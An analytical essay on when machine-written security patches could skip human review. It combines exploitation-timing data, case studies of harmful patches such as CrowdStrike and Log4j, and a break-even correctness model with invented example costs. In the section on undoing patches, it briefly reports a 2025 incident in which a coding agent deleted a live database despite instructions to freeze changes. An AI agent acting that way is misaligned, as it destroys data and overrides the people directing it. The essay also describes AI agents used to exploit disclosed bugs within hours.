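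The average time from patch to first attack combines zero-days, which attackers use before a patch exists, with vulnerabilities they first use after the patch. Mandiant studied 138 vulnerabilities from 2023, of which 97 were zero-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. If attackers first used 70 per cent of vulnerabilities 20 days before the patch and the other 30 per cent 23 days after it, the average would be about −7 days, yet anyone who installed patches within three weeks would be safe from attacks on that 30 per cent. In the 2023 data, attacks that came after a patch most often began within a month, and nearly all began within six months.

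VulnCheck, another security company, measures the time to attack from the day a vulnerability appears in CVE, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that 495 vulnerabilities had their first known attack in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to that attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The percentages below come from counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

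| First known attack | 2025 (884 vulnerabilities) | First half of 2026 (495) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32 days to a year after | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

The median fell mainly because fewer of the newly attacked vulnerabilities were more than a year old. The share of first attacks that came within a month of publication hardly changed, at 38 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. Garrity, however, reads the lower median as a sign that attackers are moving faster.

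The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of newly disclosed, high-severity vulnerabilities with confirmed attacks rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. VulnCheck counted vulnerabilities of any severity that were attacked within 31 days, and its count stayed close to 200 per half-year from 2024 to 2026. Both could be right if attackers have shifted towards more serious vulnerabilities.

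### How few vulnerabilities attackers use

These timings cover only vulnerabilities with a known attack, and most vulnerabilities have none. Garrity reports that the number with a first known attack in early 2026 was 1.4 per cent of the number published in the same period, down from 2.7 per cent in late 2023. That implies about 35,000 were published in early 2026, and the roughly 200 that attackers used within 31 days were about 0.6 per cent of them.

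Among vulnerabilities with a known attack, 39 per cent had one within a month of publication, compared with about 0.6 per cent of all published vulnerabilities. Someone deciding whether a new patch can wait a week for review doesn't yet know if anyone will attack the vulnerability it fixes, so the 39 per cent figure greatly overstates the danger for a typical one.

The 0.6 per cent figure counts a vulnerability as attacked if an attack occurred anywhere in the world, so the risk to any one company is lower. It also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. The risk varies widely, since a flaw in an internet-facing firewall is much more attractive to attackers than one in a little-used desktop program. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery, Garrity found known attacks on 14, or 1.3 per cent, so AI-found bugs do not seem to be unusually dangerous.

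The few vulnerabilities that attackers do use cause serious losses. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31 per cent of breaches, more than by any other method. Ransomware featured in 48 per cent of breaches, and the median ransom paid was $139,875, which excludes the cost of lost business and recovery. The report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, so it mostly predates the strongest current models.

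CISA's rules for US federal agencies reflect this uneven risk. A directive that CISA (2026) announced in June requires agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them defer the rest. According to CyberScoop, agencies have three days to fix a vulnerability that meets all four of the directive's criteria. Garrity says the criteria are evidence of attacks, potential for automated attacks, high technical impact and exposure to the public internet.

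### What the attack records miss

The lists differ on which vulnerabilities attackers have used. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 239, while CISA's list has 82 and VulnCheck's has 495. Using CISA's count instead of VulnCheck's would lower the ratio of attacked to published vulnerabilities from 1.4 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. VulnCheck's decoy servers recorded attacks on 61 of its 495 vulnerabilities, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

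A longer list isn't necessarily more representative. A third of VulnCheck's entries concern software for managing website content, including many WordPress add-ons. Patchstack, a company that tracks WordPress vulnerabilities, was the first to report 70 of the attacks. The list therefore covers WordPress well but may miss attacks on less closely monitored software.

The dates are also unreliable. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) points out that a catalogue's date normally shows when someone produced evidence of an attack, which may have started earlier. It also found 11 vulnerabilities in a European catalogue with patch dates earlier than their disclosure dates, which suggests that some dates are approximate. The recorded gap between attack and patch may therefore be too long or too short.

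Late evidence of attacks makes attackers look slower than they are. Unnoticed attacks make the risk look smaller than it is, while using only attacked vulnerabilities makes it look larger. These errors can't be cancelled against one another, but the last is probably the biggest for anyone estimating the danger of an ordinary new vulnerability.

### From a published patch to a working attack

Attackers can find the hole that a patch closes by comparing the old and new versions of the program. In an older study of 11,079 public exploits, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that exploits appeared an average of 37 days after the patch. About 23 per cent appeared within a week of the patch.

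Several reports from 2026 suggest that AI now shortens this step. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes a framework, discovered by Google, that was designed to do this. In September, Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined attacks from January to August. According to Greig's (2026) article about it in The Record, Google saw one group attack a hole in BeyondTrust's software within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven. Google's researchers said only that it was "possible" that attackers found it easier to analyse patches with AI than to discover new holes.

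*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) gives a more direct example. In August 2026, one person used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack a print-management server through two bugs disclosed four days earlier. Starting from an empty workspace, the agents made their first real break-in in under four hours, and the campaign compromised 395 organisations. The article appeared in an investment firm's newsletter, but its count comes from GreyNoise, a security company that tracked the campaign.

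Attackers may not need to see a patch to find the bug it fixes. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose agents found an unpatched bug from a rough idea of what it concerned. If that is common, a project can no longer assume that a bug stays secret while its maintainers discuss the fix, and a week of review becomes more dangerous.

Kutscher, however, did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. VulnCheck (2026) found that much of that year's growth in published exploits came from AI-generated code, some of which did not work. Its count of early attacks was still flat in the first half of 2026. The individual cases show that AI can turn a disclosure into an attack within days or hours, but the broader counts end too early to show how often this happened later in 2026.

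Faster attacks make installing patches quickly more valuable, but also make early release riskier for users who install slowly. If a project publishes a machine-written patch a week sooner, attackers can study it a week sooner, while many users will still take a month or more to install it.

### Four harmful changes

Four well-known cases show different ways a software change can do harm, though only two of the changes were security fixes.

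**Log4j, 2021.** Log4j is a widely used logging library for Java. Attackers could make a server fetch and run their code by getting specially written text into a log message. The first fix, version 2.15.0, stopped Log4j from acting on such text in ordinary messages and restricted remote lookups to approved addresses and protocols. But in some non-default configurations, an attacker's text could still trigger a lookup through another part of the log entry, and researchers found a way past the address check. Apache, which maintains Log4j, first rated the remaining vulnerability as a minor risk of crashes, then raised the rating to critical. Version 2.16.0, released three days after the first fix, turned the lookups off by default.

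Many agents made a similar mistake in Team Atlanta's 2026 test. The incomplete human fix was still much better than none, because it closed the route attackers were using against default installations.

**Debian, 2006 to 2008.** A maintainer of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, removed two lines from OpenSSL, an encryption library used by many programs, to silence warnings from a memory-checking tool. One of the lines mixed random data into the pool from which OpenSSL made its keys. Without it, only the process number varied, and it had at most 32,768 values, so an attacker could generate every likely key of a given type and size in advance.

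The keys looked normal and encryption still worked, so ordinary tests could not detect the fault. The maintainer had asked about the lines on an OpenSSL mailing list, but nobody who replied identified the danger. Owners had to install the corrected package and also replace every key that the faulty version had made. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) scanned more than 50,000 web servers for *When Private Keys Are Public* and found 751 with weak keys. Of the servers that were vulnerable four days after the announcement, 30 per cent were still vulnerable almost six months later.

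**Windows 7, 2018.** Meltdown was a processor flaw that let an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system. Microsoft's January patch for Meltdown on 64-bit Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 set one permission bit incorrectly in the tables that control which memory a program can use. Any program could then edit those tables and give itself access to all the computer's memory. This hole let attackers read memory faster than Meltdown had, and also change it, though they still needed a way to run a program on the machine. The researcher Ulf Frisk described the hole in late March, and Microsoft released an emergency fix two days later.

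**CrowdStrike, 2024.** CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows and regularly receives files describing suspicious behaviour to look for. On 19 July 2024, the company sent a file with a rule that used a 21st input value, but the installed software supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing value, the software accessed memory outside the list of inputs and crashed Windows. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

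The file was configuration content, so reviewing a code patch would not have caught the error. The case is still relevant because an automatic check failed. CrowdStrike's validation program was also written for 21 values, so it approved the file. Earlier tests had let the 21st field match anything, so the software never tried to read it.

| Change | Time until a corrected version or withdrawal | Known cost |
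|---|---|---|
| Log4j 2.15.0 | 3 days | A second round of urgent updates; no separate estimate |
| Debian's OpenSSL | About 20 months | Replacement of all affected keys; no total estimate |
| Microsoft's Meltdown patch | About 12 weeks | No estimate of any attacks through the hole |
| CrowdStrike's file | 78 minutes | $5.4 billion in direct losses to large US companies, as estimated by the insurance analyst Parametrix |

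Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike file crashed 8.5 million Windows devices. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at $500 million. CrowdStrike withdrew the file quickly because the failure was obvious, but it had already sent the file to customers everywhere. If it had started with a small group of machines, it could have noticed the crashes and stopped. A gradual release would have done little about Debian's weak keys, because they caused no visible failure.

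It is hard to tell how much of the work of responding to the Log4j vulnerability was due to the incomplete first fix. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the episode, reported that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response. Most of that work would probably have been necessary even if the first fix had been complete.

### How often vendors withdraw or revise updates

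Well-known failures don't show how often patches do harm, because people rarely write about the many updates that worked. One of the few systematic counts, *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002), examined 136 vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2001, of which 112 had patches. Vendors later withdrew or revised 20 of the 112 initial patches, or 18 per cent. They replaced 19 of those 20, and three of the replacements were faulty too.

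That is higher than Li and Paxson's estimate that about 5 per cent of security fixes introduced new errors, but the two rates measure different things. A vendor may also revise a patch because it was incomplete or failed to install. Since 2001, vendors have changed how they test and distribute updates.

Beattie and colleagues used their data to work out when an administrator should install a patch, and suggested waiting until 10 or 30 days after release, when other users would have run into many of its faults. That advice looks risky now that attacks can begin within days. The advice also depends on other people installing the same patch first. If a company has an AI write a patch for its own software and installs it immediately, nobody else will have tested it.

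More recent vendor records mostly describe individual problems. In January 2018, for example, Microsoft paused its Meltdown and Spectre updates for some computers with AMD processors because the machines would not start afterwards. Microsoft also publishes known issues for Windows updates, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from a list of problems unless it includes the number of machines each problem affected.

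### The cost of an average bad patch

Estimating what bad patches cost requires an average over all of them, including those that caused little inconvenience or that nobody noticed. A few disasters could account for almost all of that average. Suppose 9,999 bad patches cost $1,000 each and one costs $5.4 billion. The average is about $541,000. If the disaster occurs once in a million bad patches instead, the average falls to about $6,400.

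Insurance claims provide at least a partial record of losses from breaches, and Verizon now publishes a separate study based on them. No comparable collection appears to exist for failed patches. To create one, companies would need to record how many updates they installed, how many they withdrew, how long each failure lasted and what it cost, including failures too small to make the news.

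## The correctness rate at which skipping human review pays

A company that installs a patch early may install a bad one, and a company that waits may be attacked through the unpatched flaw. Administrators faced this choice long before machines wrote patches, and researchers have built several models of it. With some changes, these models can also be used to calculate how often a machine's patches would need to be correct before a company should install them without human review.

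### Models of when to install a patch

Beattie and colleagues, who counted the withdrawn and revised patches of 1999 to 2001, proposed that an administrator should install a patch at the first time t when

F(t) × R + I ≤ B(t) × K.

F(t) is the chance that the patch is bad and nobody has noticed yet, R is the cost of recovering from a bad patch, and I is the cost of installing it. B(t) is the chance of a break-in on an unpatched machine, and K is the cost of recovering from a break-in. F falls as other users try the patch, and B rises as attack tools spread.

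They had data only for F. Half of the 20 faulty patches were found within 17.5 days, but one took 500. Because they could not estimate B, they based their suggestion to wait 10 or 30 days only on bends in the curve for bad patches, without accounting for how fast attacks arrived. They also joked that the advice would work much less well if everyone followed it.

The rule is also flawed because Beattie and colleagues assume that the total expected loss is lowest on the day when the two expected losses are equal, which isn't generally true. Suppose the expected loss from a bad patch starts at $10,000 and falls by $100 a day, while the expected loss from attacks starts at zero and rises by $500 a day. The two are equal after about 17 days, when they total about $16,700. Installing the patch on the first day would have meant an expected loss of $10,000. Waiting another day is worthwhile only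 if it reduces the expected loss from a bad patch by more than it increases the expected loss from attacks.

Later models put more weight on differences between organisations. *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies*, by Ioannidis, Pym and Williams, simulated a year of patches that arrived at random and varied in severity. Its military organisation valued secrecy more than keeping systems running, while its financial firm valued both equally. The table shows the longest wait under the best policy when an unscheduled installation costs three times as much as a scheduled one.

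| | Patches for users' computers | Patches for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Military organisation | 6 days | half a day |
| Financial firm | 10 days | 3.5 days |

These figures illustrate a method, since the inputs came from conversations with practitioners rather than records of attacks. *Optimal Policies for Security Patch Management* similarly finds that no single policy suits every system, and that the best choice depends largely on the costs of setting up an installation and disrupting the business. *Security Patch Management* models a vendor who chooses when to release patches and a customer who chooses when to install them. Their combined loss is lowest when both follow the same cycle. Sharing the costs can align the two schedules, but making the vendor liable for damage can't do so by itself.

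Di Tizio and colleagues (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, instead used records of more than 350 real attack campaigns by 86 groups of persistent, well-organised attackers. They asked which update policies would have protected a company using five common products, such as Microsoft Office and Adobe's Acrobat Reader. Two of the researchers summarised the results in a 2023 column, *Are Software Updates Useless against Advanced Persistent Threats?* More than half of the campaigns exploited no software vulnerability. Installing every update immediately gave the best protection, but companies that spent a month testing each update were statistically no safer than companies that updated only when someone had published a vulnerability.

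A published reply, *Updates, Threats, and Risk Management*, objected that the study compared immediate updates with delays of a month or more, although many organisations take only days. After the discovery of Shellshock, a serious security flaw in a common Linux program, the furniture company Ikea tested the fix and installed it on 3,500 servers in under three hours. The reply also pointed out that the study left unclear whether attackers who got in without a software vulnerability later exploited one, which an update could still block. Most of the attack reports gave only the month, so the data can't show how much a five-day delay for review would increase the risk of attack.

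All these models concern vendors' patches, which become safer to install as other customers try them. When a company has a machine write a patch for its own software, waiting helps only if someone uses the time to check the patch.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the share of patches that are correct, h the chance of a successful attack per day, D the number of days review takes, and L the loss from an attack. Let H be the harm from a bad patch and r the share of bad patches that review stops. When h is small, the expected loss from attacks during review is about hDL.

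| Choice | Expected loss if the patch is correct | Expected loss if the patch is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Install at once | 0 | hDL + H |
| Wait for review | hDL | hDL + (1 − r)H |

If the patch is correct, installing it at once saves hDL. If it is bad, installing it at once costs an extra rH, the harm that review would have prevented. Skipping review therefore pays when p × hDL is greater than (1 − p) × rH, which means

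p > rH / (rH + hDL).

The value on the right is the break-even correctness rate. It depends only on the ratio of the expected loss from waiting to the harm that review prevents. The break-even rate is 50 per cent when that ratio is 1, 9 per cent when it is 10, and 91 per cent when it is 0.1.

The rule assumes that a bad patch gives no protection during the review period, that reviewers approve every correct patch, and that a good replacement is ready as soon as they reject a bad one. H has to include everything a bad patch does later, such as leaving the original hole open after the review would have ended. The rule counts the delay from review but not the cost of the reviewer's time. For an obscure hole like the one below, adding $400 for four hours of that time lowers the break-even rate only from 98.8 to 97.8 per cent.

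### Three invented cases

In each of these cases, review takes five days and stops 80 per cent of bad patches. The 80 per cent figure is an optimistic assumption, since nobody has measured what share of wrong machine-written security patches reviewers stop.

| Case | h | L | H | hDL | rH | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hole under attack | 2% | $1m | $50,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 | 29% |
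| Obscure hole | 0.01% | $1m | $50,000 | $500 | $40,000 | 99% |
| Widely shared component | 2% | $10m | $5m | $1m | $4m | 80% |

The first two cases differ only in the chance of attack, which moves the break-even rate from 29 to 99 per cent. The third vulnerability is as likely to be attacked as the first, but a bad patch for it does a hundred times as much harm.

The next table shows the average gain or loss per patch from skipping review if 61 per cent of patches are correct, the rate for Codex's PoC-stopping patches on PatchBench, and if 88 per cent are correct, the rate a good extra check might achieve.

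| Case | 61% correct | 88% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hole under attack | gain of $45,400 | gain of $83,200 |
| Obscure hole | loss of $15,300 | loss of $4,400 |
| Widely shared component | loss of $950,000 | gain of $400,000 |

For the shared component, whether skipping review pays depends on the extra check, and no automatic check tested so far has been shown to work that well on current agents' security patches. A good check would also leave mainly subtle mistakes for the reviewer, so r would probably fall. If r fell from 80 to 40 per cent, the break-even rate for the shared component would fall from 80 to 67 per cent.

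With the costs of the first two cases, skipping review pays at a correctness rate of 61 per cent if the chance of attack exceeds about 0.5 per cent a day, and at 88 per cent if it exceeds about 0.11 per cent a day. For a typical new vulnerability, VulnCheck's counts imply a chance of roughly 0.02 per cent a day (0.6 per cent in the first month), which gives a break-even correctness rate of 98 per cent. Counting unnoticed attacks would lower that rate, and using the smaller risk to any one company would raise it. On these costs, most patches should wait for review, except those for holes that attackers are already using or will probably use within days.

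D should include only the days that skipping review would save. In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) argues that the expensive parts of fixing a vulnerability come after someone has written the patch: checking for regressions, adapting the fix to older supported versions, scheduling a release and waiting for customers to upgrade. He presents this as an argument to test, because he knows of no published breakdown of the costs. If a colleague reads the patch during five days of regression tests, skipping the review saves no time.

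The value of h is not a fixed property of a vulnerability either. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) warns against judging a policy by replaying past attacks, because attackers change their targets when defenders change what they protect. If many companies installed patches from the same few models without reading them, attackers would have a reason to learn those models' usual mistakes. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models AI releases as a game in which an attacker can either turn its own discovery into an exploit or work backwards from a patch. Attackers' success in that model depended most on how fast defenders could test and write patches, which is a reason to speed up testing as well as patch writing.

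### Different kinds of bad patch

A single value for H hides large differences between bad patches. An incomplete patch leaves the security hole open, whereas a patch that breaks a feature may still stop the attack. The next example applies this distinction to 100 patches for holes under attack. The mix of patches is loosely based on Codex's results on PatchBench, plus one patch that opens a new hole, and the costs are invented.

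| Kind of patch | Number | Stops the original attack | Harm from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61 | yes | none |
| Incomplete | 24 | no | $20,000 |
| Breaks a feature | 14 | yes | $60,000 |
| Opens a new hole | 1 | yes | $500,000 |

Installing all 100 immediately closes 76 of the original holes five days earlier, which saves $7.6 million. The 39 bad patches do $1.82 million of harm, and review would have prevented 80 per cent of that, or about $1.5 million. Skipping review therefore gains about $6.1 million. Under the simple rule, the estimated gain would have been $4.5 million, mainly because the rule leaves out the benefit of patches that break a feature but stop the attack. The one patch that opened a new hole did slightly more harm than all 24 incomplete ones combined.

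But the $20,000 figure for an incomplete patch is based on someone noticing the problem one day after the review would have ended, which is unlikely if everyone believes the vulnerability is fixed. In Li and Paxson's data, developers took about six months to correct an incomplete security fix. The next table varies only the time until someone notices, keeping the 2 per cent daily chance of attack and the other figures the same.

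| Extra days until someone notices | Harm from each incomplete patch | Result of skipping review, per 100 patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | gain of $6.1m |
| 10 | $183,000 | gain of $3.0m |
| 30 | $455,000 | loss of $2.2m |
| 180 | $974,000 | loss of $12.2m |

This weakens the case for skipping review when an attack is likely, which is where the case looked strongest. A high chance of attack raises the expected loss from waiting for review, but also from an incomplete patch that goes unnoticed. The break-even rate of 29 per cent therefore holds only if the company keeps testing for the vulnerability after installing the patch.

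The calculation undervalues patches that stop the attack currently in use. Suppose an incomplete patch cuts the chance of attack from 2 to 0.2 per cent a day, and a correct fix would otherwise have arrived on day five. Going without a patch for those five days carries a total risk of about 10 per cent. The incomplete patch takes 50 days to reach the same total, so it does more good than harm if someone notices the remaining hole before then. Le and colleagues call a superficial patch worse than none because it gives false assurance, and they are right about cases where the hole stays open longer than 50 days.

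### One error on many machines

When a vendor sends a patch to a thousand customers, both the attacks it prevents and the harm it may do grow with the number of customers. If both grow in proportion, the break-even rate stays the same. But failures that happen together often do more harm than the same number spread over a year, because technicians can't help every customer at once and customers can't switch to a competitor that is also down. If simultaneous failure tripled the harm to each customer in the first case, the break-even rate would rise from 29 to 55 per cent.

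Averages also don't show whether losses are spread out or happen all at once. If a thousand companies each install a different patch, and each patch has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, about ten companies will get a bad one. If they all install the same patch, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will and a 1 per cent chance that all will. The average is ten in both cases, but an insurer or a government would much prefer the first.

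Having each company generate its own patch may spread the risk less than it seems to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when one model, or several similar ones, writes, defends and tests software, every stage can miss the same flaw. It cites an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents based on 23 models write 48 versions of the same program. The versions often failed together, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Taking the majority answer of three versions still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Checking a patch with a different model is therefore worthwhile, but that model's approval is weaker evidence than an independent opinion would be.

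### Other choices besides waiting or skipping

A company can install a patch at once and have someone review it during the following days. Let E be the part of the harm that a bad patch does before the reviewer gets to it. The break-even rate becomes

rE / (rE + hDL).

If a quarter of the harm in the shared-component case occurs within the first five days, E is $1.25 million and the break-even rate falls from 80 to 50 per cent. Installing first would then pay at a correctness rate of 61 per cent. For the obscure hole, the same assumption lowers the break-even rate only from 99 to 95 per cent.

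Later review works especially well for incomplete patches, because the vulnerability would have been open during those five days anyway. It helps little with a patch that does most of its damage within minutes, as CrowdStrike's file did. It also depends on someone doing the review, and a busy team has little reason to return to a running patch that nobody has complained about.

Being able to undo a patch quickly also reduces E, at least for failures that people notice. But undoing it reopens the original hole and can't recover stolen data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions to freeze changes. The company recovered the data from a snapshot. The paper proposes that an accountable person define in advance which actions a machine may take alone. Each should be reversible within a time the organisation can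 tolerate, and people should audit them afterwards. A patch to a web server that stores no data could qualify, but one that rewrites customer records probably would not.

A temporary block can make the vulnerability harder to exploit while someone reviews the patch. Red Hat's *Managing IT operations when AI outpaces your patching cycle* describes automation that responds to a security alert by isolating the affected machine, tightening its network rules or cancelling a stolen password. Red Hat, which sells this software, presents these steps as a way to gain time to prepare a tested patch.

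Suppose a block on the shared component costs $20,000 a day in lost service and stops 90 per cent of attacks. Waiting five days for review then costs $200,000 instead of $1 million, with $100,000 from lost service and $100,000 from the remaining attacks. Installing the patch without review costs less than waiting only if more than 96 per cent of patches are correct, because a bad patch would leave the component with neither the block nor a working fix. A company with a cheap, effective block should therefore use it and wait. Sistany would still count the hole as unfixed, and a company that counts it as fixed may leave the block in place and never install the patch.

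Faster review can have a similar effect. If an expert can review the patch within three hours, the expected loss from waiting in the first case falls from $100,000 to $2,500, and the break-even rate rises from 29 to 94 per cent. Even if the hurried expert stops only 40 per cent of bad patches, the rate is 89 per cent. In an emergency, a company should compare installing the patch unread with the quickest useful review it can arrange, not with its usual five-day wait.

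### How many patches it takes to prove a rate

Before skipping human review, a company needs evidence that its system's correctness rate exceeds the break-even rate. If the system's true rate were exactly the break-even rate, p, the chance that n independent patches would all be correct is pⁿ. If pⁿ is below 5 per cent, n correct patches in a row are evidence, at 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is higher than p.

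| Rate to exceed | Correct patches needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 29% | 3 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, n patches without an error support an error rate below about 3/n, so 300 support a rate below about 1 per cent. If one error is allowed, showing the same rate takes about 470 patches. Getting 87 of 100 patches right would be enough to show that a system's correctness rate exceeds 80 per cent.

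A good system can easily fail the stricter tests. A system with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted level, has only a 22 per cent chance of producing 299 correct patches in a row. Even a perfect score on the 213 PatchBench tasks would support only the claim that the error rate is below about 1.4 per cent for bugs like those in the benchmark.

In 1Password's study, an attempted patch with automatic validation cost an average of $2.11 with OpenAI's model and $2.81 with Anthropic's, so 300 would cost less than $900. That excludes confirming that each patch closes the security hole completely and preserves the program's behaviour. At four hours per patch, checking all 300 would take 1,200 hours of expert time. If the experts caught every wrong patch, finding no errors among the 300 would support an error rate below 1 per cent. If they missed half of the wrong patches, it would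 only support a rate below 2 per cent.

The test patches also have to cover many different bugs and resemble the ones the system will meet later. Three hundred attempts at six vulnerabilities are weak evidence about a seventh. Sistany expects automated repair to clear the well-understood bugs first, leaving a queue with more flaws in how a system's parts fit together. A correctness rate measured on the well-understood bugs would then be too high for those that remain. A company that switches to a new model, or lets the same model work with different tools, may have to measure the rate again.

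Rare disasters are even harder to rule out. To show that at most one patch in 10,000 causes a catastrophe, a company would need to see about 30,000 patches without one. A test that large is unlikely, so limiting the damage any one patch can do is more practical than trying to prove that disasters won't happen.

### Who would remove the reviewer

In the Open Source Security Foundation's guide, Wheeler tells developers not to assume that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability. He compares AI systems to junior developers who write straightforward code well but struggle with local context and complex situations. He writes that AI systems do better when the fix involves only a few neighbouring lines and someone has told them what is wrong. Wheeler applies this assessment to the models of 2026 and gives no correctness rate at which human review could end.

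Anthropic's advice to keep experts as the final reviewers likewise applies only to current models. 1Password takes a similar view: "A generated patch is a candidate, not proof that the vulnerability is fixed." Leano (2026), in *Xint’s Auto-Remediation Approach*, goes further, saying that no enterprise could want an AI that deploys to production unsupervised. Xint, a security vendor, benefits from that view because it promotes repair that involves engineers.

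People who call for autonomous patching often mean installing patches automatically, not writing them, as in Security Boulevard's *Autonomous Patching Has Arrived and it’s the New Cybersecurity Baseline* (2026). It reports that 77 per cent of organisations in a 2025 survey needed a week or longer to deploy patches, and that in a 2026 survey 59 per cent finished within six days. Automatic installation shortens what is usually the longest part of the delay, and a company can use it for vendor-reviewed patches without trusting any machine-written code. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends that organisations measure how long their patches take and work out which safeguards are critical and which are only bureaucratic habit.

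Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* comes closer to making the case for machine-written patches. It describes how organisations might find and patch holes in the software they run, including software from outside vendors, without waiting for an official fix. The article labels this speculation and raises the questions of whether such patches would be correct and who would be liable for them.

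Another objection to mandatory review is that reviewers may not be stopping bad patches. The Cipher Brief's *the limits of human oversight at machine speed* describes human review as potentially both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage, and raises the question of whether the people supposedly in the loop provide real oversight. The break-even rule represents this with r, the share of bad patches that reviewers stop. If reviewers of the shared component stopped only 10 per cent of bad patches, the break-even rate would fall from 80 to 33 per cent, and if they approved everything it would be zero. A company with such weak review could skip it and lose little, or improve it.

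*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes keeping people in charge without having them approve every change. They would decide what the software should do, answer for the results and be able to stop the system. How much more they should do depends on how serious, reversible, urgent and exposed to attackers an action is, and whether an independent tool can check it.
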